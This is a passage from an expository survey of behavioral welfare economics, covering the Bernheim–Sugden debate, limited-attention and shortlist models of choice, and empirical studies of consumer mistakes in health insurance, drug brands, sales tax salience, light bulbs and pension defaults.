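Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Households sometimes pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing, and we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. We can't make a similarly safe assumption about whether people would rather have apples or candy. Infante and colleagues discuss the Amsterdam experiment and agree that being hungry now is a poor reason to change next week's order, but this shows only that the choices conflict and doesn't tell us which one is wrong.

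Sugden would therefore judge policies by the opportunities they give people. He compares the problem to choosing a pension at 30. You can want a larger pension without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. By the same reasoning, the worker benefits from being able to order an apple and then change her mind.

This does not help someone who can provide only one snack. It also conflicts with Kőszegi and Rabin's point that seeing candy might itself make her worse off. But people may dislike having others remove their options, even ones they would remove themselves, as the 2025 survey on retirement savings suggested.

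### Replies to Sugden

Bernheim denies that his approach needs an inner rational agent. He too thinks that "true preferences" are a fiction, and he accepts that a person's direct judgments can vary with context. He says he uses "mistake" only for errors of fact or logic.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden concedes that Bernheim's way of handling conflicting choices involves no inner rational agent, and admits that it was unfair to call it "rather unhelpful". But he thinks Bernheim does rely on such an agent when he discards a choice, because he has to suppose that the person would have chosen differently if she had reasoned correctly.

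The philosopher Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel by starting from what a person cares about now. We can then ask what she would prefer after ideal, well-informed reasoning that leaves those concerns unchanged. Sugden replies that the concerns may depend on the situation. If the worker cares more about her health when she plans and more about pleasure when she eats, the reasoning has no fixed starting point.

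*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. The defense therefore does not need to assume a hidden reasoner. But the worker could make her attitudes fit together by favoring either snack, so we cannot tell from coherence alone which one to give her.

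*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the conflict as one between the principle that the ranking used to judge welfare should not depend on context and the principle that consumers should be sovereign. It is hard to keep both. In the snack example, no ranking that ignores the time of choosing can fit both of the worker's choices.

### Can misunderstanding be defined without a view of welfare?

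Bernheim and Sugden disagree most sharply about an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. In Bernheim's simplified version, a saver considers two investments. One puts $10 into an account that earns 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. The first also pays about $24, so a saver who understands this and cares only about the money should value them equally.

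Suppose the saver would pay $20 for the promise but only $15 for the account, and fails a test on compound interest. Bernheim discards the $15 valuation and treats both investments as worth $20. If the account costs slightly more than $15, the saver turns it down and loses almost $5 in value.

Sugden objects that an interest rate and a final amount are equally correct descriptions of the same investment, like the same sentence in two languages. Compound interest is just the rule for translating between them. A saver with no training in finance may never form a belief about the final amount, so there may be no false belief to correct. Sugden considers it elitist to infer from people's ignorance of financial mathematics that their everyday decisions are mistaken.

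Bernheim suggests a way to find out which description matters to the saver. Someone who knows only the interest rate might pay to learn the final amount, while someone who knows the final amount might pay nothing to learn the rate. This is a good answer because two descriptions can be equally accurate without being equally useful. But it works by finding out what the saver cares about, and Bernheim admits that an analyst must take a stand on which aspects of experience contribute to well-being. He would ask people what they care about, though not how much, to help make that judgment.

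If the worker cares only about which snack she eats, she understood her options, but if she cares about how she will feel for the rest of the afternoon, she may have misjudged the effect of the candy. We therefore have to decide which consequences matter before we can identify a misunderstanding, but we don't have to decide first that the apple is better.

Correcting a misunderstanding can also shift a person's attention. The worker may choose the apple if she is told how much sugar the candy contains, but the candy if she is reminded how good it tastes, even though both pieces of information are true. If the conflict remained once she understood everything relevant, Bernheim would count both choices and leave the snacks unranked. His definition can therefore accommodate this objection, but it does not always determine which option is better for her.

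### When people override others' choices

In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied what people do when they can restrict someone else's choices. Participants acting as "choice architects" decided which options another participant could choose from. Each option was a set of payments on particular dates, so a chooser could be more or less patient. The architects could also give advice, but they often removed impatient options anyway, believing that this helped the chooser.

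They did so even when all the payments were in the future. Present bias is a poor explanation for this because, as in the snack model, it changes a choice only when one of the options is immediate. If someone prefers an earlier €10 to a later €15 when both payments are in the future, present bias is not the reason, and an architect who wants only to correct that bias should leave the €10 option available.

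In *Projective Paternalism*, an earlier version of the study, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2019) compare three motives an architect might have. She might act as a well-informed planner who serves the chooser's welfare, remove options that she wishes she could resist herself, or try to make other people's choices match her own aspirations. The results fit the last motive best. In the office example, a colleague who takes away the worker's candy would do so because he aspires to eat apples, not because he struggles to resist candy.

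The architects' choices in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported. These findings mean that a colleague's sincere belief that the worker would be better off with the apple is weak evidence that she would be. They do not show that the restrictions made the choosers worse off, since an architect can be right about someone else for the wrong reason.

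## Inferring preferences from models of limited attention and other shortcuts (2002–2026)

Some economists try to explain why a person's choices conflict instead of deciding which ones to discard. They model how the person falls short of picking the best option, work out which patterns of choice the model rules out, and ask which preferences could explain the choices they observe.

The four choices that illustrated Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, P*, are a useful test case. Offered two snacks at a time, a person takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the candy and the candy over the apple. Offered all three, she takes the apple. P* ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the candy, but leaves the apple and the candy unranked.

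### Using several rankings

A person may have more than one ranking and use different ones for different menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, show that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options.

To see why, pick an option that she doesn't take from the full menu, such as the banana. For each of the other options, write down a ranking that puts that option first and the banana second. If she takes anything other than the banana, the ranking with that option at the top explains it. If she takes the banana, some other option must be missing from the menu. The ranking that puts the missing option first explains this choice, because the banana is the best of what remains.

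For the three snacks, this gives two rankings. "Apple, banana, candy" explains every choice except her choice of candy, and "candy, banana, apple" explains that one. The two rankings are exact opposites, and we can't tell from her choices which one to use if we want to make her better off.

An explanation that uses N − 1 rankings can fit any pattern of choices, so it has no empirical content. Explanations with fewer rankings cannot fit every pattern, and Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of patterns such explanations can fit shrinks to zero as the number of options grows. They give the example of a diner who orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also has frog's legs. Two rankings are enough to explain these choices, and the explanation is convincing because the diner has an obvious reason to switch between them. A kitchen that serves frog's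 legs may also be good at steak.

Counting rankings can also make simple behavior look complicated. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one easy rule, but explaining that person's choices takes three rankings when there are eight slices and ten when there are a thousand.

### Shortlists

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti proposed a model that rules out much more. A person applies two criteria, always in the same order. The first removes every option that is worse by that criterion than another on the menu, and the second picks from the rest.

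Their example is a commuter whose choices among three routes follow the same pattern as the snack choices. Route B has less traffic than route C, and the commuter finds the other traffic comparisons too hard. Route C is the shortest, followed by A, then B. When all three are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B. When B is closed, nothing rules out C, so the commuter takes it. The snack chooser might likewise rule out candy whenever there is a banana, because a banana is also sweet and healthier. She might then choose by taste, liking candy best and bananas least.

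A complete set of choices fits this model exactly when it meets two conditions:

- If a person chooses an option from each of two menus, she also chooses it when the menus are combined.
- If she chooses steak over fish when there is nothing else, and still chooses steak when the menu includes a long list of pizzas, she doesn't choose fish when it includes only some of those pizzas.

The first condition rules out choosing a banana over an apple and over candy, but choosing the apple when all three are available. If neither the apple nor the candy can eliminate the banana alone, they can't eliminate it together. Manzini and Mariotti show that adding more criteria doesn't make this pattern possible.

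With three options, there are 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking fits six and a shortlist fits twelve. The six that the shortlist adds are all cycles like the one in the snack choices. Such cycles can be common. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 experiment in which 64% of subjects had at least one cycle among three options.

But a good fit doesn't identify the criteria. We could also reproduce the four snack choices by using P* itself as the first criterion and a preference for candy over apples as the second. Even if we knew the criteria, we would have to decide what they imply about welfare. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveler who first rejects any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then uses a complicated rule to choose among the rest. The hotels rejected in the first step are probably worse. But a shopper who first rejects everything that isn't on special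 offer may reject what she would have liked best.

### Options that go unnoticed

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person has one ranking and chooses the highest-ranked option she notices. Any choices would fit this assumption alone, because she might notice only the option she chooses. They therefore also assume that removing an option she doesn't notice doesn't change which other options she notices.

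This is true of an online shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, since removing a product from the second page doesn't change the first. It is also true of someone who sensibly decides which options are worth inspecting, provided she can learn nothing from the menu itself about how good they are.

Now suppose she takes x from a menu, but takes something else once y is removed. If she hadn't noticed y, removing it would have made no difference, so she must have noticed y and preferred x to it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and those that follow from them by transitivity, are all we can infer about her ranking. A complete set of choices fits the model exactly when the comparisons contain no cycle.

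Removing the banana from the full tray changes the snack chooser's choice from the apple to the candy, so she prefers the apple to the banana. Removing the candy changes nothing. The menus with two snacks reveal nothing either, because removing one leaves her no choice. Three rankings therefore fit:

| Ranking | What she must have overlooked |
|---|---|
| apple, banana, candy | the apple, when only candy was with it |
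| apple, candy, banana | the apple, when only candy was with it, and the candy, when only a banana was with it |
| candy, apple, banana | the candy, whenever there was a banana |

The last one is easy to picture if the bananas are lying on top of the candy. P* ranks the banana above the candy, but two of the three rankings place the candy higher.

These choices are weak evidence for the model, because it fits all 24 possible patterns of choice from three snacks. Only the full tray can reveal a comparison, and that comparison always favors the snack she took from it, so the comparisons can't form a cycle. Refuting the model takes at least four options. Under the model, perfectly consistent choices also reveal nothing about a person's preferences, since she may notice only what she takes.

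Stronger assumptions about attention let us infer more about preferences from choices. If a person notices at least two options on every menu, her choices from pairs reveal her whole ranking. The snack chooser's choices from pairs form a cycle, so this assumption must be false for her.

de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, examine a model of choice overload, in which a person who notices an option on a large menu also notices it on any smaller menu that contains it. The snack chooser noticed the apple on the full tray, because she took it. She must then have noticed it when it was next to the candy, and she took the candy. So she prefers candy to apples.

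If we accept both this assumption and that of Masatlioglu and colleagues, the only ranking that fits is candy, then apple, then banana. A planner who followed P* and gave her a banana instead of candy would replace her favorite snack with her least favorite.

### Can P* get a ranking backwards?

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which their own assumption is enough to show that P* is wrong. We can call its four products apples, bananas, pears and cherries. A customer likes cherries best, then apples, pears and bananas, but visits only the first aisle of the supermarket. Each aisle has room for two products, and the boxes of apples and bananas are too big to share an aisle. The shop puts bananas and pears in the first aisle whenever it has them. It puts cherries there only if room remains after it has placed everything else.

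The customer never buys apples when the shop has bananas, because the apples are then in the second aisle. If the shop has only those two, she buys bananas. P* therefore ranks bananas above apples, the reverse of her true preference.

Her other purchases reveal the error. When the shop has all four products, she buys pears. When the bananas run out, the apples move to the first aisle and she buys those instead, so she prefers pears to bananas. When the pears run out too, she switches from apples to cherries, so she prefers apples to pears. She therefore prefers apples to bananas.

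Bernheim would reply that the model itself needs defending. He favors a standard based on choice because it doesn't require assumptions, which may be impossible to verify, about people's underlying objectives and how those lead to choices. The four snack choices support his concern, because a shortlist and limited attention both fit them perfectly but suggest different things about what she likes. In the supermarket example, we know that P* is wrong only because we are given the customer's tastes and how she shops.

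But P* is a good guide to what people prefer only if they know what is available. Bernheim and Rangel partly accept this. They think an analyst should consider evidence that a person believed she was choosing from a different menu, as Masatlioglu and colleagues note. If we know that the customer never enters the second aisle, we can treat her purchase of bananas as a choice from the first aisle only, and it no longer counts as evidence against her preferring apples.

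The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do when nobody knows what the person noticed. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest collecting data on what people notice, for example by tracking shoppers' eye movements or recording which products they view online. This seems better than relying on either approach alone, since it replaces an assumption about attention with evidence.

### Working backwards from a known distortion

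A similar method works when someone's ranking seems to change with the circumstances. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume the person has one true ranking and some mental process distorts it. For each possible true ranking, they list the rankings the process could make the person display. They keep only the true rankings that could have produced all the observed rankings.

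Suppose someone always sees snacks in alphabetical order: apple, banana, candy. On Mondays she takes candy whenever she can, and otherwise an apple. On Fridays she takes an apple whenever she can, and otherwise candy. P* doesn't rank the apple and the candy, because her choices on the two days conflict.

She may be satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. If nothing is, she goes back and takes the best one. On Monday she passed over the apple and the banana to reach the candy, so neither was good enough, and the candy must be better than both. She also took the apple over the banana that day, so the apple comes second. Friday's choices don't contradict this, because she may have been less demanding and stopped at the apple. The only ranking that fits is candy, apple, banana.

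Her choices could have contradicted this explanation, as they do another version of satisficing. In that version, people who find nothing good enough take the last option they see. She would then take the banana from a tray of apples and bananas on Mondays, but she takes the apple.

Preferences are easier to infer if we know how each situation distorts choices. Suppose a shop displays candy next to the till, which we assume can only make candy more tempting. If a shopper takes an apple anyway, she prefers apples to candy. If she takes the candy, we can't tell which she prefers, because the display may have swayed her.

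Rubinstein and Salant also find a case in which someone always ranks bananas above apples but must prefer apples. She gives two rankings on different occasions:

- candy, banana, apple, dates
- dates, banana, apple, candy

They assume that anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking also reverses everything in between. If her true ranking were the first one, then when she put dates above candy on the second occasion, she would also have put the apple above the banana. She didn't, so the first ranking can't be her true one. Only two rankings pass the same test, and the apple is above the banana in both. Few real errors are likely to work this way, so the example shows that P* can fail but not that it often does.

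An adviser can also distort choices by misunderstanding a request. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) describe an AI agent that, asked for an interesting economics paper on political polarization, recommends one from a political science journal. They assume that the agent still considers an option when the request is broadened, so if it recommends x for a broad request and y for a narrower one, it must rank x above y. But several rankings usually fit the same recommendations, so the agent may not share the user's preferences even if every recommendation suits her.

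### Missing menus

Most of these tests assume that an economist observes a choice from every menu. Ten options form 1,013 menus with at least two options each, far more than most data sets contain. Earlier researchers, including Manzini and Mariotti, handled missing menus by checking whether a model could describe the observed choices. But de Clippel and Rozen show that data can pass such a test even though the model could not have produced them.

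Their example has six choices. With snacks in place of letters, they are:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| apple, eclair | eclair |
| eclair, fig | fig |
| apple, banana, date | date |
| apple, date, eclair | apple |
| banana, date, eclair | banana |
| banana, eclair, fig | eclair |

An earlier test of limited attention would accept these choices. But consider what the person would take from a menu of just a banana and a date, which nobody has offered her:

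1. She takes the apple from the apple, date and eclair, but the eclair once the date is gone. So she prefers apples to dates.
2. She takes the date when there is also an apple and a banana, so she can't have noticed the apple. Removing it would change nothing, and she would take the date over the banana.
3. She takes the eclair from the banana, eclair and fig, but the fig once the banana is gone. So she prefers eclairs to bananas.
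4. She takes the banana when there is also a date and an eclair, so she can't have noticed the eclair. Removing it would change nothing, and she would take the banana over the date.

She can't do both, so the model is wrong about her.

Missing menus also make each choice less informative. If an economist removes two unchosen options at once and the person's choice changes, the economist learns only that she prefers her original choice to at least one of them. Many such either-or statements are hard to check together, and De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing either limited attention or shortlisting on incomplete data is NP-hard.

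It becomes easy if the data contain the right menus. For limited attention, it is enough to observe the person's choice from the overlap of two menus whenever her choices from those menus conflict. In the example, that would include the menu with only the banana and the date. For shortlisting, it is enough to observe her choice from every pair of options, and from every set of three options where her choices from the pairs form a cycle.

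### When attention has a cost

Someone who overlooks an option may have decided that looking harder wasn't worth the effort. Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015) developed a test of whether people allocate their attention optimally, without assuming how much effort attention takes. The test requires data on how often a person takes each action under each set of facts, such as how often she says that a closed box holds apples when it does and when it doesn't.

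The test has two parts. First, the person must make the best use of what she has learned. If she is usually wrong when she says "apples", she should say something else. Second, she must focus her attention where it is most valuable. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when a correct answer pays €1, but only 70% of the time when it pays €10. On average she earns €0.90 from the first task and €7 from the second, or €7.90 in total. If she swapped her levels of attention between the tasks, she would earn €0.70 and €9, or €9.70, for the same total effort. Her behavior therefore fails the test, however much effort each level of attention takes.

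If she is instead right 70% of the time for €1 and 90% of the time for €10, her choices make sense. Raising her accuracy from 70% to 90% is worth an average of €0.20 on the first task and €2 on the second, and she made the extra effort only on the second. Her choices therefore show that avoiding this effort is worth between €0.20 and €2 to her.

Caplin and Dean found in experiments that, in simple cases, people adjusted how closely they attended based on the rewards, as the theory predicts. This suggests that some inattention is a reasonable response to the effort that attention takes. But the calculation with the boxes works because we can assume the person prefers more money to less. For someone choosing between an apple and candy, we would have to use the same choices to work out both what she wants and how closely she attended.

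## How economists identify consumer mistakes in data (2009–2026)

Economists can tell tastes from mistakes more easily when they know more about a purchase than what the buyer chose. For example, they may know that two products differ only in price, or that some buyers understand a product better than others. This knowledge lets them identify particular choices as mistakes, but each method also needs an assumption that they cannot confirm from the purchases.

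### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

The easiest mistakes to recognize are those in which a buyer pays more and gets nothing for it. American employers often let staff choose between health plans that cover the same care but differ in the premium, which everyone pays, and the deductible, which is the amount a patient pays each year before the insurer starts paying. Suppose one plan has a premium of $600 and a deductible of $1,000, another has a premium of $1,300 and a deductible of $500, and both pay all bills above the deductible. An employee's total cost for the year is then:

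| Medical bills | $1,000 deductible | $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| none | $600 | $1,300 |
| $500 | $1,100 | $1,800 |
| $1,000 or more | $1,600 | $1,800 |

The plan with the higher deductible costs at least $200 less even in a year of serious illness, so it dominates the plan with the lower deductible. Neither poor health nor a dislike of risk can explain choosing the dominated plan.

In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm whose plans were priced in this way. Most employees chose dominated plans, and the extra cost came to 24% of the premiums they paid. Low-income employees were especially likely to choose dominated plans.

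Other firms offered menus like this one. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimated that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan was financially better for a wide range of medical needs. The expected saving was typically more than $500 a year. They suggest that employers may create such menus unintentionally. If people with large medical bills prefer low deductibles, the low-deductible plan costs more per member, and an employer that passes this difference on to its staff can make the premium gap larger than any possible benefit from the lower deductible.

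To call these choices mistakes, we have to assume that money is the only difference between the plans that employees care about. An employee with no savings might reasonably prefer a larger deduction from each paycheck to a sudden $1,000 bill. Bhargava and his coauthors tested this kind of explanation with hypothetical choices and concluded that most people who picked dominated plans did so because they understood insurance poorly, not because they had an informed dislike of high deductibles. Their evidence makes this one of the strongest cases of a mistake in the literature. But the method works only when one option is worse in every respect, and few menus include such an option.

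### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

Medicare Part D, the American program of prescription drug insurance for older people, has a much less convenient menu. When it began in 2006, the typical person could choose from more than 40 plans sold by competing private insurers. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2011) combined records of the plans people chose and the drugs they took, and estimated that the gap in cost between a person's cheapest and most expensive plans was about as large as the average cost of a plan.

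Suppose a retired woman can choose between two plans, and her usual drugs would cost her the following:

| | Premium | Expected cost of drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from insurer A | $300 | $900 | $1,200 |
| Plan from insurer B | $500 | $300 | $800 |

She chooses A. Abaluck and Gruber would suspect that she gave too little weight to what she would spend at the pharmacy compared with the premium. They tested for this by using people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of a plan. A dollar is worth the same whether it goes to an insurer or a pharmacist, so someone who chooses well should give both costs equal weight. But people gave premiums much more weight than their own expected drug costs. Abaluck and Gruber call such patterns "choice inconsistencies".

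But the woman may know that insurer A answers the phone promptly and pays claims without argument. The records don't show the quality of service, and she may be willing to pay $400 for it. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, asked whether people's choices could be explained without psychological biases. They found that 79% of enrollment decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory. They also compared two versions of Abaluck and Gruber's model, and the version without biases better predicted choices in data they had not used for estimation.

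Abaluck and Gruber (2016) replied, in an article with the same title as their first, that tests of this kind are bound to miss many mistakes. In the example, if service counts as a feature of a plan and we don't know how much the woman values it, her choice is consistent with the axioms however much more plan A costs. We could reject her choice only if another plan were at least as good in every respect, such as a cheaper one from insurer A with the same coverage. With dozens of plans that differ in several ways, a person could choose at random and often pass the test.

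The 79% is therefore not the share of people who chose well. The other 21% did not necessarily choose badly either, because the test relied on the assumptions that people had full information, that switching plans took no effort, and that the data contained no errors. For example, someone who kept an expensive plan to avoid a day of paperwork would fail the test.

The two sides also disagree about which model predicts better. Abaluck and Gruber report that their model passes the checks that Ketcham and colleagues proposed and that, on comprehensive measures of fit, it outperforms one in which people maximize expected utility. More accurate predictions would not end the dispute, because a model in which people pay extra for insurer A makes the same predictions whether the insurer is really better or only has a more familiar name. In their reply, Abaluck and Gruber treat the value of brands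 and of plan features that researchers can't observe as a normative assumption, and examine how their results change with it.

Both sides looked at the same decisions but disagree about whether willingness to pay for something the data don't measure should count as a taste or an error. To make progress, we need evidence about what the brand is worth.

### What pharmacists buy

One way to get such evidence is to look at what experts buy for themselves. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, matched records of household purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. The average household bought a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with only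 9% for pharmacists.

Pharmacists differ from other people in more than their knowledge of drugs, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared shoppers with similar incomes who bought from the same chain in the same area and quarter. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every brand on the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. Nurses knew far more about headache remedies than lawyers, although lawyers had more education and earned more. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference to what they bought, which suggests that occupation matters mostly because of what people learn from it.

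Expertise also seemed specific to the product. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper, but health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt. If experts were simply thriftier, we would expect them to save money on everything.

To conclude that other shoppers make mistakes, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that a brand has the same true value for everyone, so all shoppers would be better off weighing it as an expert does. This value need not be zero. If pharmacists had bought Bayer as often as everyone else, the method would have implied that people were right to pay for the brand. This is roughly what happened with most groceries. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everybody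 bought headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on those remedies.

The assumption could fail even for identical tablets. Someone who believes that Bayer works better may get more relief from it, because a painkiller's brand can have a placebo effect. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that telling such a person the truth could make her worse off. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, her well-being would then depend on her belief about the pill as well as the pill itself, and economists could not infer from her purchases how much the belief matters.

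Experts are also of little use when people's tastes differ. A pharmacist knows more than a shopper about aspirin, but not about whether the shopper would enjoy an apple more than candy. In the Medicare dispute, an expert could work out which plan is cheapest for the retired woman, but she may know better how much she hates waiting on the phone.

### Showing the full price

Another approach compares shoppers' choices with those similar shoppers make when the facts are easier to see. Most American shops display prices without sales tax and add it at the till. For *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) persuaded a supermarket in Northern California to let them add tags showing the price with tax for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants for three weeks. Shoppers had already been paying the 7.375% tax, so the tags should not have changed the choices of anyone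 who took it into account.

With the tags, sales fell by about 8% compared with similar products in the same store and toiletries in two other stores. Chetty and colleagues compare this fall with the effect of a price rise as large as the tax. A 1% price rise reduces sales of these products by between 1% and 1.5%. If the figure is 1.5%, the larger price rise would reduce sales by about 11%. The tags had about three-quarters of that effect, so shoppers normally respond to the tax only a quarter as strongly as to the price. If the figure is 1%, the expected fall is only about 7%, which means that shoppers normally ignore the tax completely.

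In a separate survey, the median shopper knew the tax status of seven out of eight products. Shoppers seem to have known about the tax but not thought about it when choosing from the shelf.

We can use the two sets of choices to work out what this inattention costs, without knowing why shoppers overlook the tax. Imagine a shop that posts a price of €1 for a banana and adds €0.50 in tax at the till. A shopper buys four bananas when the tag says €1, but only two when it says €1.50. Suppose she would buy a third banana only if the full price on the tag were €1.40 or less, and a fourth only if it were €1.10 or less. Each costs her €1.50, so by overlooking the tax she loses €0.10 on the third banana and €0.40 on the fourth, or €0.50 in total.

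The calculation treats her choices as correct when the tag shows the full price. Chetty and colleagues describe this as an application of Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because it relies on only one set of choices. Ignoring the other choices is less controversial here than in most cases, since hardly anyone would defend a preference for not knowing the price. But we couldn't use the same method to determine whether the shopper is right to want two bananas once she has seen the full price.

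A more practical weakness of the experiment is that the 750 new tags may have put shoppers off for other reasons, perhaps because they looked strange or made people feel that the store was overcharging. Chetty and colleagues therefore also compared two kinds of beer tax across American states from 1970 to 2003, where no new tags were involved. Increases in the excise tax, which is part of the posted price, reduced beer drinking about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax, and the gap persisted over time.

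### Light bulbs and the value of information

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) used clear information to judge whether governments should ban inefficient light bulbs. Incandescent bulbs are cheap to buy, but compact fluorescent bulbs use a quarter of the electricity and last about eight times as long. A ban might help people who buy incandescents only because they overlook these savings, but it might not help people who dislike fluorescent light.

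In an online experiment with a nationally representative sample, each person received $10 and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 combinations of prices. Some participants then learned that eight years of light would cost $16 with the fluorescent bulb and $56 with incandescents. Others read about unrelated facts, such as trends in bulb sales. Everyone then made the 15 choices again, and the experimenters carried out one of each person's 30 choices.

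When both packages cost $4, the information raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77%. It raised the amount people would pay for that bulb by $2.30 on average. On this evidence, a subsidy of about $3 would be best for consumers as a group, because it would encourage uninformed people to buy the bulb that they would want if they knew the costs. But many people still wanted incandescents after reading about the savings, and some would pay much more for them. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that a ban would hurt these people more than it helped the others, so poor information and inattention do not justify one. (Their calculation leaves out environmental benefits.)

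Because the experimenters asked about many prices, they could also see how much each person's valuation changed. Sales alone can be a misleading measure of this change. Imagine 100 shoppers who would buy incandescents at equal prices. Ten would switch to fluorescents for a discount of less than $1, two more would switch for between $1 and $2, and the other 88 strongly prefer incandescents. If information makes the fluorescent bulb worth $2 more to everyone, 12 people switch. An economist who sees only the sales, and knows that a $1 discount persuades ten people, might assume ten switches per dollar and conclude that the information was worth about $1.20. In the experiment, sales near the market price implied a value of $0.94, but the people concerned had raised their valuations by $2.11 on average. Studies that infer the size of a mistake from sales, including the one on sales tax, may therefore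 get it wrong.

All this assumes that the information corrected people's beliefs and directed their attention to energy costs, but did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call such information a "pure nudge" and regard this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, the information might also have led participants to guess that the experimenters wanted them to save energy. To check, the experimenters also told half of the informed participants that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up, which should have made that guess less likely. Their choices did not differ detectably from those of the participants who heard only about the savings.

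The results were less clear in a real shop. Allcott and Taubinsky gave customers of a large home improvement retailer similar information. It had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs they bought, and an effect of more than about 5 percentage points was unlikely. These customers may already have known more because the shop displayed information about energy use, or they may have been too busy to take in what they heard. In the first case, they made fewer mistakes than the online participants, but in the second, their purchases reveal little about how many mistakes they made.

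### People who ignore the default

A tag with the full price is clearly a better basis for choosing than one without it. Defaults are harder to deal with because neither default is obviously the clearer presentation. Suppose a company enrolls new workers in a pension plan only if they ask, and 50% do. It then enrolls workers unless they object, and 80% of the next group stay in. It is unclear from these rates how many workers prefer to be in the plan.

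Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with the workers who would make the same choice under either rule. If someone enrolls when it takes effort and also when it takes none, it is plausible that she wants to be enrolled. The difficulty is that each worker faces only one rule, so we can't observe who these people are. But we can work out how many there are if we make two assumptions:

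1. The two groups of workers are alike, apart from the default they face.
2. The default only ever pulls people toward itself. Nobody enrolls when they have to ask but leaves when enrollment is automatic.

The 50% who ask to enroll would then also stay in if enrollment were automatic, so they enroll under either rule. The 20% who opt out of automatic enrollment would not have asked to enroll, so they never enroll. The remaining 30% follow the default. If none of them wants to be in the plan, 50% of all workers prefer enrollment, and if all of them do, 80% prefer it. The two enrollment rates alone can't narrow this range of 50% to 80%.

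We can be more precise about the workers who choose consistently. They make up 70% of the total, and 50 out of every 70, or 71%, enroll. This figure is useful even if the second assumption is wrong. Suppose some workers defy the default, for example because they resent being told what to do. The same two enrollment rates then allow other possibilities:

| | Nobody defies the default | 10% defy it | 20% defy it |
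|---|---|---|---|
| Always enroll | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Never enroll | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Follow the default | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of consistent workers who enroll | 71% | 80% | 100% |

Since no more than 20% can be defiant, at least 71% of the consistent workers prefer enrollment. But the range for the whole workforce is no longer narrow. If 10% defy the default, for example, between 40% and 90% of all workers could prefer to enroll.

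To estimate the share of all workers who prefer to enroll, we have to assume something about the followers. The simplest assumption is that they have the same preferences as the consistent workers, which would put the share at 71%. But people may follow a default because they don't care much about the outcome, or because they are young and have little money to save. Goldin and Reck therefore stress that we need to study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the default. They illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrollment in pension plans.

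Here is a simple way to do this. Suppose half the workers are young and half are older, and their enrollment rates are:

| | Must ask to enroll | Must ask to leave | Share of consistent workers who enroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30% | 80% | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Older | 70% | 80% | 70 of 90, or 78% |

The average rates are still 50% and 80%. But young workers are more likely to follow the default and less keen to enroll, so followers probably want the plan less than consistent workers do. If we assume that followers resemble consistent workers of their own age, about 69% of workers prefer enrollment, instead of 71%. The correction would be larger if age made more difference, but it would still miss any difference between followers and other workers of the same age.

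P* does not rank the two options for a worker who follows the default, so Goldin and Reck's method can reveal more about the workforce's preferences, but only under these extra assumptions. It also assumes that a consistent choice is a good one. A worker who wrongly thinks her employer will keep her contributions if she changes jobs may refuse to enroll under either default. The method would count her as preferring not to enroll, although she might enroll if she knew the truth. Knowing what most workers prefer is also not enough to choose a default, because the benefit of being enrolled and the trouble of opting out matter too.

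### Letting people correct themselves

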